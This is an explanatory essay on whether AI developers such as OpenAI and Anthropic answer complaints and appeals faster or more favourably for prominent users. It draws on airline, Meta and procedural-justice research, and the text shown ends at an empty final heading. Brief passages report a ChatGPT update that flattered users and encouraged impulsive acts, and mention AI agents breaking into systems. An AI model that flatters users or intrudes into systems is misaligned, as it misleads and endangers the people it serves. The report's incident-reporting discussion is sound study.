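# Status-dependent responsiveness in AI complaint handling, appeals and model behavior

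## How people complain to AI developers and where status can enter

Status-dependent responsiveness is a company's tendency to handle a complaint better or worse depending on who sends it. Status means a complainant's fame, office, wealth, connections, audience or commercial value, as the company or its AI model perceives them. Responsiveness means whether a complaint gets an answer, how fast, from whom and with what result. A status gap is the difference in treatment when two complaints have equal merit and urgency but the more prominent sender fares better. Researchers have measured a status gap at airlines, but the evidence on AI developers so far consists mostly of single cases and the companies' own descriptions of how they take complaints.

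These complaints concern language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write their own, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers police the use of these models partly through automated moderation, software that flags content or accounts that seem to break the rules. OpenAI combines it with human review, according to the company's *Transparency & content moderation*. A customer who objects often first reaches an AI support agent, a language model the company uses to answer questions and sometimes pass cases to a person.

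Suppose two people pay for the same plan and use a chatbot for the same harmless work, but one has two million social media followers and the other has two hundred. A faulty classifier flags them both, the company closes their accounts, and both appeal. At Anthropic, each would log in with the banned account, fill in a form and wait for the company's Safeguards team. Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal. At OpenAI, each would follow the link in the ban notice, or use a public form if they can't access the notice. OpenAI says they should supply the account's identifiers and any relevant context, and that it will reverse the ban if the appeal succeeds.

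Neither company's instructions for appeals mention fame or the price of the plan. If the two users get different results, the cause is something the instructions leave out. For instance, an employee may have seen the famous user's angry post, or a reviewer may have recognised the name.

### The published channels

The appeal form is one of several redress channels, or ways a person can ask a company to correct a decision or a harm. OpenAI's *AI phone support* and Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describe most of the others. The security channels in the table below come from a survey of 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

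| Complaint | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful ban | Link in the ban notice, or a public appeal form | Form behind the login of the banned account |
| Billing, access, product faults | Help-centre chat, starting with a virtual assistant | Support messenger, starting with the AI agent Fin |
| Unsafe or illegal output | In-app report or Report Content form | Safety email address, or a web form for content |
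| Personal data | Privacy Portal | Privacy email address |
| False and damaging statements about a person | Report Content form, as a legal request | Web form, as content that breaks local law |
| Security vulnerabilities | Form on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd | Form on the bug-reporting site HackerOne |

Small differences in a complaint change how a person submits it. At Anthropic, a banned individual fills in the appeal form, a member of a paused organisation clicks a button to request a review, and someone warned by mistake sends an email. Anthropic also has separate inboxes for requests to correct personal data and reports of erroneous or biased answers, although a complaint about a false statement about a named person could plausibly belong in either. Members of the public can also report Claude's output, which matters because a model may misdescribe someone who has never used it.

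Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that even many researchers who look for flaws in AI systems did not know of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or could not tell which one applied. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion contributes to a habit of posting jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety measures) on social media instead. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and OpenAI's and Google's forms do not, which matters because a company that knows who sent a report can look the sender up.

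### Informal routes

An informal route is a way to reach a company outside its published channels, such as a viral post, a journalist's enquiry or a message to an acquaintance who works there. People commonly turn to one after the published channel has failed.

Nick Vecchioni, a Claude customer who believed Anthropic had overcharged him, emailed support on March 7, 2026. An AI agent answered within two minutes and pointed him to a refund procedure that did not cover his kind of charge. He asked for a human and was still waiting a month later, when he published *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the executive in charge of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, was replying online that spring to users who thought the tool had become worse. Anthropic declined to answer the magazine's specific questions on the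 record.

Journalists can succeed where customers have failed. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's Facebook and Instagram accounts after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times stepped in. A large audience does not guarantee success. Camille Hanson and her husband had nearly a million followers for their language-teaching business, but Meta rejected their appeal after a week and ruled out another review.

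A company's own public forum falls somewhere between published and informal complaint channels. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a support employee acknowledged that a fault had wrongly closed some accounts and offered to look into one poster's case personally. Balakhonov, in *Account Deactivated in Error*, asked for help on the same forum and learned that staff could not handle such reviews there. The known fault may explain the difference. Nothing suggests that either man was famous, but offers of personal help like this one go to people who post where staff are reading.

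### Five points where status can change the result

The two banned users' complaints can fare differently at five points: whether anyone notices the complaint, its place in the queue, who reads it, how much discretion that reader has, and what remedy the company offers.

The best measurements of whose complaints get noticed come from airlines. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) examines 173,662 complaints that customers sent to seven US airlines on Twitter in 2014 and 2015. The airlines answered 46% of them. After controlling for the airline, the day of the week, the number of complaints in the preceding hour and the wording of the complaint (sorted into 40 clusters), the study found that each 2.7-fold increase in a customer's followers, or one unit on a logarithmic scale, raised the odds of a reply by 5.5%.

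If the slope stays the same throughout, a complainant with two million followers would have about 64% higher odds of an answer than one with two hundred, enough to raise a 46% chance to roughly 58%. That advantage is considerable but smaller than the difference between companies, as Southwest answered 36% of complaints and American 57%. The study was observational, so it could not rule out every hidden difference between famous and ordinary complainants. It also has little bearing on viral posts, since 98% of the complaints had one retweet or none.

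Once someone has noticed a complaint, triage determines who at the company will handle it and how soon. In the same data, replies came about 3% sooner for each 2.7-fold increase in followers, which would cut the famous user's wait by about a quarter. Among AI developers, Anthropic's *How to get support* states that response times depend on the severity of the issue and on the customer's plan, and that owners and administrators on qualifying Enterprise plans get prioritised options in an outage. Of these two criteria, only the plan is related to status, because it reflects what the customer is worth to the company. The page also warns that a second request about the same problem usually slows the answer, so a worried customer who writes twice may wait longer than one who knows to write only once.

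The customer's plan also affects who reads a support request. Free users of Claude get the AI agent Fin, with human help only for deleting an account when they cannot do it themselves. Subscribers to individual paid plans can reach the human support team if Fin cannot resolve the issue. In a company with an Enterprise plan, access depends on rank. Since June 8, 2026, the owners have chosen which members may reach a human, and everyone else gets only AI support, according to Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support*. At OpenAI, a virtual assistant responds first, and a human agent steps in if it cannot resolve the issue, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*. OpenAI asks customers to state their subscription tier, which it says helps it find and verify the account. It has not disclosed whether the tier also affects the order of replies.

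Readers of complaints also differ in what they can do. OpenAI's telephone agent, an AI system, cannot file a report, start an account review or transfer the caller to a person. It has no discretion, so a celebrity who calls will get no further than anyone else, but it also lacks the authority to correct a mistake. Correction requires escalation, which means passing the case to someone with more authority or discretion, and a familiar name can sway that person's decision in a doubtful case. An employee who may waive a rule has to decide for whom, and unless the company records the reasons, nobody can later check whether fame was one of them.

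Evidence on remedies is thinner and more mixed. An earlier study by Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, *Whose and What Social Media Complaints Have Happier Resolutions?* (2017), asked 1,500 randomly chosen customers who had complained to one US airline on Twitter how they felt afterwards. The more influential customers were more often satisfied. The airline may have given them more, but the paper also raises the possibility that cheerful people attract followers and are easier to please. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) looked for favouritism in how Twitter acted on harassment reports and found no relationship between follower counts and the likelihood of action. That null result carries limited weight because the researchers had no follower data for accounts that Twitter had already removed, and the remaining sample was small and biased.

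### Deliberate and unplanned preference

Companies sometimes favour certain users as a matter of policy. Anthropic, for example, publishes its support tiers, and Meta kept a list of accounts that it shielded from ordinary enforcement. Contact-centre software can also give some customers preference in the queue. The supplier Genesys once integrated the Klout score, a rating of a person's online influence, so that client companies could route influential customers to specialised agents. It is unclear how many clients did this.

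A company can also favour high-status customers without anyone deciding that it should. Gunarathne and colleagues name three possible causes of the gap they found at the airlines: explicit policy, the incentives of the staff who answer on social media, and stereotypes about popular people. Their data cannot distinguish between them. An employee who has time for ten replies and picks the ten most visible complaints will favour famous customers even if no manager has asked for it. Air France-KLM's head of e-commerce insisted that special treatment for famous people was not company policy, because it would backfire, but a company can have a status gap without such a policy.

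An investigator should therefore look for different evidence depending on whether the preference was deliberate. Deliberate preference leaves traces such as a price list, a routing rule or a register of protected accounts. Unplanned preference shows only in the outcomes, so finding it means comparing similar complaints from different people. Twitter's 2015 customer-service guide warned businesses that anyone could do this by opening an account under any name, sending in complaints and working out the company's priorities from the replies. It advised them to choose criteria that would not embarrass them in public.

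### Complaints as safety information

Unequal treatment is unfair to the person who waits longer. It also affects what a developer knows about its products, since complaints are one way it learns of failures.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows how much can depend on user complaints. In March and April 2026, the company made three changes that lowered the quality of the tool's work for different users at different times. One contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, yet it passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that neither the staff's own use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. The company credited users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online with making it possible to find and fix the faults.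 By then, users had been complaining for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

Similarly, Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 had missed a decline in quality that users were reporting. Willison's post *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These controls protect customers, but they also mean that engineers may not see a failure that nobody reports.

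Some of these failures directly affect safety. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints from users.

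People also learn about AI incidents from sources other than complaints. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the developers themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that after one such case at OpenAI, developers found similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. Unlike a breached company, which has security staff and logs, a person who has received dangerous advice or whom a model has falsely accused of a crime usually has only a complaint form.

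If the complaints that staff notice come mainly from prominent people, the developer will misjudge which harms are common. For example, one fault might harm 20 well-known users and another 100 ordinary users. If all of them complain, but staff notice 90% of the complaints from well-known users and 10% of the rest, the developer will count 18 cases of the first fault and 10 of the second. A developer that set its repair order by these counts would fix the first fault first, although the second harmed five times as many people.

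## Deciding which differences in treatment are justified

Companies have good reasons to treat some complaints differently. If one person reports that a chatbot encouraged a friend to take an overdose and another disputes a $20 charge, staff should read the overdose report first, whoever sent it. Cases are harder to judge when there is a good reason to prioritize a complaint and its sender is also prominent.

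The philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrates the distinction with roads, as Wolff explains in a review of Scanlon's *Why Does Inequality Matter?*. If a government paves the streets of the rich first because it favours them, the poor have a legitimate grievance. If it does so because geology or climate makes those streets more urgent, the poor have no such grievance, although the rich still benefit. Wolff adds that the objection returns if every such decision seems to benefit the rich. Unequal results alone are therefore not enough to show that a company favours some complainants. The test is whether it would have handled the same complaint in the same way if someone unknown had sent it.

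### A formula for the status gap

As a number, the status gap is the average response to high-status complainants minus the average response to ordinary ones, among complaints of the same description:

G(x) = E[R | high status, x] − E[R | ordinary status, x]

R is the response on the investigator's chosen measure, such as 1 for a reply and 0 for silence. E is the expected value, or average over many complaints, and the vertical bar means "given". The variable x describes the complaint's severity, urgency, strength of evidence and number of people affected. G(x) is the gap among complaints with the same x. If R is something people want less of, such as hours of waiting, a negative G favours high-status complainants.

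Leaving out a relevant factor, such as urgency, can make a status gap appear where none exists. Suppose a company answers 90% of urgent complaints and 40% of the rest, regardless of who sent them. If 30% of complaints from well-known people are urgent, but only 10% of complaints from everyone else, the company will answer 55% of complaints from well-known people and 45% of the others. Urgency accounts for the entire difference of 10 percentage points, so the status gap is zero.

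An average over all complaints can also hide a gap that exists only in doubtful cases, so G is worth calculating separately for clear and doubtful ones.

Choosing what goes into x is partly a moral decision, because the investigator excuses any difference in treatment that x accounts for. If x included the price of the customer's plan, the gap would by definition exclude any advantage that paying customers get. Follower counts, job titles and spending therefore have to be left out of x.

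Even the four permitted features can bring favouritism into the calculation. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of an employer who applies the same rule about criminal records to applicants of every race. If the police have discriminated, equally qualified applicants will have different records, and the neutral rule will pass on the earlier bias. A support agent can similarly introduce bias by marking a senator's minor complaint as severe because a senator sent it. An investigator who trusts that rating will compare the complaint with severe complaints from ordinary users and underestimate the gap in treatment. It is safer to have people who cannot see the sender's name rate severity and evidence again.

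Small advantages can also add up when a complaint passes from a support agent to a reviewer and then a manager. Bohren and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in which racial discrimination accumulated across several rounds of hiring. A test of only the final decision would miss differences in treatment at earlier stages.

Military hospitals allow an unusually clean measurement of this kind of gap, because everyone's rank is visible. In *How Power Shapes Behavior*, Schwab and Singh (2023) analysed 1.5 million visits to US military emergency departments, where the queue largely determines which doctor a patient sees. Among patients of the same rank, those who happened to outrank their doctor received about 2.5% more effort and were 15% less likely to be admitted to hospital within 30 days. Army Times' *Military doctors treat higher ranking patients better, study says* (2024) gives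 the difference in effort as 3.6% in the later published version of the study.

The study never compares a colonel with a private, so differences in health between the ranks cannot explain the result. The effects were larger when the departments were busiest, which suggests that testing a complaint channel in a quiet week could miss a gap that appears when there is a backlog.

### Five measures of response

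The size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on what R measures.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply | Whether the company answered | An automatic acknowledgement may count as an answer |
| Time to a human reply | Hours until a person responds | An average over answered complaints leaves out people who never heard back |
| Access to full authority | Whether the case reached a reviewer who can apply every rule and exception | A reviewer with authority can still decide wrongly |
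| Correct outcome | Whether independent reviewers who cannot see the sender agree with the decision | A correct decision may come too late to help |
| Remedy | What the company restored, refunded or repaired | Larger losses call for larger remedies, so the losses have to match |

None of these measures captures whether complainants felt listened to. Psychologists study that feeling as part of procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made.

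An experiment with the US Congress shows how an organisation can pass on one measure and fail on another. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members about a bill. All the members had given money to political campaigns. The emails to a random third of the offices described the members as donors, while the emails to the other offices described them only as constituents.

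The offices granted a meeting of some kind to 48.4% of the groups described as donors and 43.3% of those described as constituents, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). However, 12.5% of the groups described as donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of those described as constituents (p = 0.006). Counting only meetings would have missed that the donor groups were about five times as likely to reach someone with real influence.

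Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a similar test in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* They sent requests for public records to municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. The result may differ from that for congressional offices because the law requires officials to answer records requests, whereas a congressional office can grant or refuse a meeting as it likes. If so, investigators should expect the largest gaps in treatment at AI companies where staff have the most discretion.

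Meta's cross-check program gives posts from listed accounts extra review before the company removes them. *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation, reports that a final decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average. Listed users still had an advantage, because the post stayed online in the meantime and Meta could not remove it until it had reached reviewers who could apply every rule and exception. Only about 0.01% of all content Meta had marked for enforcement reached those reviewers through cross-check.

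Delay therefore benefited listed users, but it harms someone whose chatbot account is closed until the company decides. An investigator has to know who gains from waiting before treating a quick decision as a good one.

Correctness is the hardest of the five to measure. A higher overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the review reverses, doesn't necessarily mean more correct decisions, though a company can easily calculate it from its own records. If a lenient reviewer forgives famous users who did break the rules, the overturn rate for those users rises, and so does the number of wrong decisions. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for judging cross-check by its overturn rate without showing that the company tracked whether the final decisions were accurate.

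### Grounds for priority in five hard cases

In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues recommended giving front-line health workers priority for scarce treatment because other patients depend on them, not because they are "somehow more worthy". They warned against extending that priority to wealthy, famous or politically powerful people, as had already happened with testing. In an earlier paper, *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel called this basis for priority instrumental value. They accepted it where a person is indispensable, but cautioned that the choice of favoured occupations is open to abuse.

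The same reasoning applies to complaints. A company should be able to name the feature that justifies priority, and an unknown person with that feature should get the same priority. If the unknown person would have to wait longer, the company is rewarding status.

Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* argues that a platform will want to be especially careful before it removes the posts of a president who regularly uses it to address citizens. The best argument for this is the number of people affected. Wrongly deleting an evacuation order that two million people would have read does far more damage than wrongly deleting a post with two hundred readers, so an hour of a reviewer's time does more good when spent on the more widely read post.

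But high office is only a proxy for reach, which a company can estimate directly, as Meta already does. Its algorithm for deciding which posts deserve a second look uses their predicted reach and the probability that removing them would be a mistake. It also gives heavy weight to the sensitivity of the account, which depends partly on how far up the company a mistake is likely to be escalated. That factor measures how much trouble a user can cause Meta, which has no bearing on the harm to readers. The same objection applies to taking extra care with a president because they might ban the platform. Wide reach is also a reason to remove harmful posts quickly, as well as a reason for care, since a harmful post from a popular account does more damage for every hour it stays online.

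The argument from reach is weaker for most complaints to AI developers. If Anthropic wrongly bans a film star from Claude, the star's fans lose nothing. If it wrongly bans a little-known programmer whose app depends on Claude, 50,000 users may lose a service, so prioritizing by the number of people affected would put the programmer first. For false statements about a person, the relevant number is how many people received the statement, which will often be higher for a celebrity. But an unknown person can lose a job because of one false answer to an employer.

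A business that pays for support has a different claim, based on its contract. Its fees help pay for support staff, and other customers can buy the same service, so the provider has a sound reason to answer its technical questions sooner. But payment does not justify judging its appeal more leniently, because whether a customer broke the rules does not depend on what the customer pays. Its safety reports also should not go ahead of equally serious ones from free users, since a dangerous answer can injure people who have paid nothing.

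The Oversight Board recommended a similar separation at Meta. Reviews that serve commercial priorities, such as disputes over advertising or spam rules, would have their own workflow or get lower priority, so that they do not take reviewers away from cases that affect human rights. The people deciding human-rights cases would not report to the teams that manage relationships with the users concerned.

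Giving priority to a security researcher with a good record is justified because her reports are more likely to be right. If six in ten of her past reports were genuine, compared with one in ten from unknown senders, a reviewer who opens ten of her new reports can expect to find six real flaws instead of one. For a similar reason, EU law gives priority to notices from approved "trusted flaggers".

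A sender's record is evidence of whether a report is accurate, but the report itself is often better evidence. If it includes steps to reproduce the flaw, staff can try them without knowing anything about the sender. Newcomers also cannot build a record if nobody opens their reports. A company that relies on records should count only past accuracy, not fame, and reserve some of its reviewers' time for people with no record.

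The strongest reason to treat a journalist in a war zone differently is the likelihood of error. Meta told the Board that, while enforcing its rules against banned organisations, it had mistakenly removed reports from places where those organisations were active. News also loses value quickly, which adds urgency. But a resident without a press card who films an attack on a phone has an equally strong claim to the same treatment.

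Lists of protected people tend to miss that resident. The Board found that Meta had a team dedicated to listing all eligible government officials, but no comprehensive system for identifying journalists and human-rights defenders, whom staff added case by case. It accepted lists as a proxy for important speech, provided the criteria were public and anyone who met them could apply. In its view, follower numbers could indicate public interest, but neither they nor celebrity should be the only criterion. Such a proxy makes most sense when a company has to act before anyone can examine the content.

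Children usually have no fame, money or connections, so giving them priority counteracts the advantages of status. It is justified because the same output may harm a child more, and a child may be less able to pursue a complaint. Age is an imperfect proxy, since an adult in crisis can be just as vulnerable, but it does indicate need. The priority belongs to the child at risk, so a report from a stranger should count as much as one from a well-connected parent.

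When complaints match on every relevant feature, handling them in order of arrival is usually acceptable, provided that complaints made through informal routes join the same queue. Persad and colleagues reject order of arrival for scarce medical treatment because well-off people hear about treatments sooner, travel faster and have more freedom to queue. Emanuel and colleagues prefer a lottery among patients with similar prospects. These concerns carry less weight in complaint handling because the stakes are usually lower and a company can hire more reviewers, whereas a hospital cannot create more donor livers.

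### Equal treatment and equal neglect

A company can eliminate its status gap by answering few complaints from anyone. Suppose company A answers 90% of high-status complainants and 80% of ordinary ones, while company B answers 20% of both. Company B has no gap, but an ordinary person is four times as likely to get an answer from company A.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) found that many methods for making algorithms fairer close the gap between groups by making performance worse for the group that was doing well, and sometimes for every group. They call this levelling down. They propose instead minimum rates of performance that a system must reach for each group. For complaints, the minimum might be that 95% of people in each group who send an urgent report hear from a human within a day. The company would then have to publish both groups'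 response rates as well as the difference between them.

However, removing a privilege is not always levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to cases where the favoured group's loss helps no one else. In complaint handling, the loss will often help others because it frees limited reviewer time for their complaints. Schwab and Singh found that doctors put less effort into lower-ranking patients on days when they also treated someone of higher rank than themselves, and that the lower-ranking patients' health suffered.

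Meta's reviewers faced a similar conflict because they had to review listed accounts before posts the algorithm had flagged from users in general. Meta's system removed many of those posts before a reviewer reached them, even though reviewers found no violation in 70% to 80% of the ones they did reach. Ending the listed accounts' priority would have freed some time for the rest. A company that drops such a privilege can check whether ordinary complainants have gained by comparing their response times and outcomes before and after the change. If only the favoured users' figures have changed, the company has closed the gap without helping anyone.

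## What research on fair procedures shows

People care about how an institution reaches a decision as well as what it decides. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied procedural justice since the 1970s, mostly in courts, workplaces and police stops. Very little of this research concerns AI companies, but it offers rules for judging their complaint channels and some examples of what happens when institutions try to follow those rules.

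### Control over the process

The field began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker. As MacCoun (2005) explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, they distinguished decision control, which is power over the final outcome of a dispute, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. Two people who bargain keep both kinds. In a courtroom with a lawyer on each side, they give up decision control but keep process control. If an investigating judge collects the evidence, they give up both.

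Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and ways of settling them, described without labels such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest method was the one in which each side presents its own case. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries that use investigating judges.

Appealing a chatbot ban is closer to facing the investigating judge, because the company makes the decision and also holds most of the evidence, including which messages its software flagged. The user controls only what they write in the appeal form. If an acquaintance on the staff tells a celebrity which message caused her ban, she can address that message in her appeal, while other users have to guess which one to address.

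In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value a chance to speak after a decision is final. Students received a goal for a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. Thibaut and Walker believed that people want process control because it improves their chances of a good result, but that does not explain why speaking afterwards made a difference. The finding suggests that a company could collect users' comments, ignore them and still seem fairer than if it had collected none.

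People's wish to be heard can also give a company more work than it planned for. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced compulsory but non-binding arbitration hearings for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to relieve its courts, but cases took longer. Few of them would have gone to trial, so the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% to 45%. Litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. An AI company that makes it easier to reach a human should likewise expect complaints from people who would otherwise have given up. Unless it hires more reviewers, the queue will grow, and staff will have more room to choose whom to answer first.

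### What treatment tells people about their standing

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation of why people want to be heard. People depend on groups that could neglect or exclude them, so they watch how authorities behave for signs of their own standing. They look for neutrality and trustworthy motives, and they take politeness and respect as signs that they are full members of the group.

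If Lind and Tyler are right, a visible status gap makes ordinary people feel undervalued as well as making them wait. A customer who has waited a month for support, then sees an executive answer a famous user within an hour, learns that the company can reply quickly and does not consider her worth the effort. An unnoticed gap would cause less resentment, though it would be just as unfair.

Several field studies suggest that treatment matters a great deal. In one that MacCoun describes, people with civil claims in US federal courts had to decide whether to accept an arbitrator's award. Their decisions were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (standardized coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). In another, researchers surveyed 996 workers who had lost their jobs. How workers felt their employer had treated them at dismissal was a better predictor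 of whether they sued than the amount they could expect to win.

These effects may be weaker at AI companies. MacCoun reports that fair procedures matter more to people who identify strongly with the group concerned, and a chatbot subscriber may not identify with the developer at all.

### Leventhal's six rules

In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for a fair procedure, which Tyler lists in *What is Procedural Justice?* The table applies them to complaints.

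| Rule | What it requires of a complaint channel | How a status gap can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar complaints get similar treatment | A famous user gets a faster answer to the same complaint |
| Bias suppression | Reviewers set aside their own interests and prejudices | A reviewer worries about what a famous user will post next |
| Accuracy | Decisions rest on good information | Staff check the logs for a well-known customer and send others a standard refusal |
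| Correctability | Someone can reverse a mistake | Only people with a contact on the staff get a second review |
| Representativeness | The process reflects the concerns of everyone it affects | Staff set repair priorities from prominent users' complaints |
| Ethicality | The process meets basic moral standards | A report of danger to life waits behind a celebrity's billing query |

A status gap always breaks the rule of consistency. Whether it also breaks the other five rules depends on how it arises. A company that decides every appeal correctly, but takes an hour for celebrities and a month for everyone else, is inconsistent without being inaccurate. Rejecting every appeal unread is consistent, but it breaks the rules of accuracy and correctability.

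The rules can also conflict. Extra review of certain accounts, such as Meta's cross-check program, may make decisions about those accounts more accurate. But it makes the process less consistent unless unknown users whose posts carry the same risks also get extra review.

### Three trials with police

Most of the field studies above compare people's impressions, so they don't show what would happen if an institution changed its behaviour. Police forces have let researchers test this in randomized trials.

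The best-known trial took place at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia, in 2009 and 2010. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned half of 60 roadblocks to the usual test, which took 20 to 30 seconds, and the other half to a longer script. Officers using the script told drivers that the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for the drivers' views on policing and thanked them, as described in CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Australia Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*.

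Drivers who heard the script thought the police had treated them more fairly. They were also more satisfied, but only by 0.18 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver from the script group would be more satisfied than one from the other group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The difference in how much drivers said they had obeyed the officer was even smaller, at 0.07 standard deviations.

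The script group was also more likely to report that their views on drink-driving had changed (18% against 15%), but drivers were not asked in which direction. Only 13.2% of the 21,000 questionnaires came back, so the drivers who answered may differ from those who did not.

In *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried to repeat the result with all 20 of Scotland's road policing units. Officers objected to a fixed script, so the researchers gave half the units a list of key messages and a leaflet for drivers. Drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved in the units that carried on as usual, but not in those that used the messages.

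The evidence that the messages did harm is weak. The differences were significant only at the 10% level, and drivers returned just 816 of 12,431 questionnaires. But the trial casts doubt on the idea that adding courteous phrases will help everywhere. Many Scottish officers already explained the stop and tried to reassure drivers, and at least 80% of responses to each question about the encounter were positive. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the messages may have made stops longer or officers' speech more mechanical, though they had no data to test either explanation. An AI company that adds a paragraph of sympathy to its standard refusals could likewise make them too long or too mechanical.

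*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 28 officers at 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Half the officers received 40 hours of training in listening, neutrality, respect and showing trustworthy motives. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course then rode along on 129 shifts. They rated the trained officers' behaviour as fairer, by 0.39 standard deviations, and saw less disrespect. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests.

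Residents of the trained officers' streets were less likely than residents of other streets to think that police harassed people or used too much force, but the two groups' ratings of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that untrained officers still answered emergency calls on the trained officers' streets, where the trained officers provided only about 49% to 61% of police time, depending on the city. A complaint channel could have a similar problem if a well-trained team handles appeals but most people deal only with the first stage.

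### The dispute over cause and effect

Police reformers hoped that treating people fairly would make them more willing to obey the law. In Tyler's theory, it does this by leading people to see the police as legitimate. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that research has not established this causal chain. In surveys, people who feel fairly treated consistently report more respect for the law, but this may be because people who respect the law judge the police more favorably.

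An older exchange shows how hard it is to settle the question with surveys. The political scientist James Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between Americans' ratings of procedural fairness and of legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance of policies, and only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that their theory predicted this. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the expected correlation between fairness and acceptance is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06. But the figure would be the same if legitimacy came first and separately influenced both fairness ratings and acceptance, so the calculation cannot show which theory is right.

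Surveys that follow the same people over time can provide better evidence. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* analyses three rounds of answers from 617 people, mostly in high-crime parts of Baltimore. It found little evidence that feeling fairly treated made people feel more obliged to obey later, and some evidence of the reverse.

Tyler replies to Nagin and Telep that experiments in other settings already provide enough causal evidence to justify reform. The trial by Weisburd and colleagues gives him some support, because recorded crime fell by 14% on the trained officers' streets relative to the others. But calls from the public about crime did not fall significantly, and recorded crime may have fallen partly because the trained officers made fewer arrests. Weisburd and colleagues doubt that explanation because the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made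 few arrests.

The case for equal complaint handling does not depend on whether fair treatment makes people follow rules. Nagin and Telep themselves accept that fair treatment has social value apart from its effect on crime. The dispute matters only if a developer claims that fairer appeals will make users follow its rules. The developer then needs evidence from its own users.

### Explanations and appeals online

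In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit and found that people who received an explanation when moderators removed a post had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from automated accounts. The study was observational, and moderators may have given explanations to the users most likely to learn from them.

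For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver and other colleagues also surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. About 37% did not understand why. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

Offering an appeal may do less for people's sense of fairness than explaining the decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran an online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made people rate the decision as fairer or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system as a whole, and an appeal form can address at most the first of these objections.

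Appeals can correct mistakes even if they don't improve the user's opinion of the company, so that result is no reason to abolish them. Automating appeals may not improve that opinion either. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used simulated complaints and found that AI service agents were better at offering suitable remedies than at handling the process or the customer well.

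### Why satisfaction surveys cannot show equal treatment

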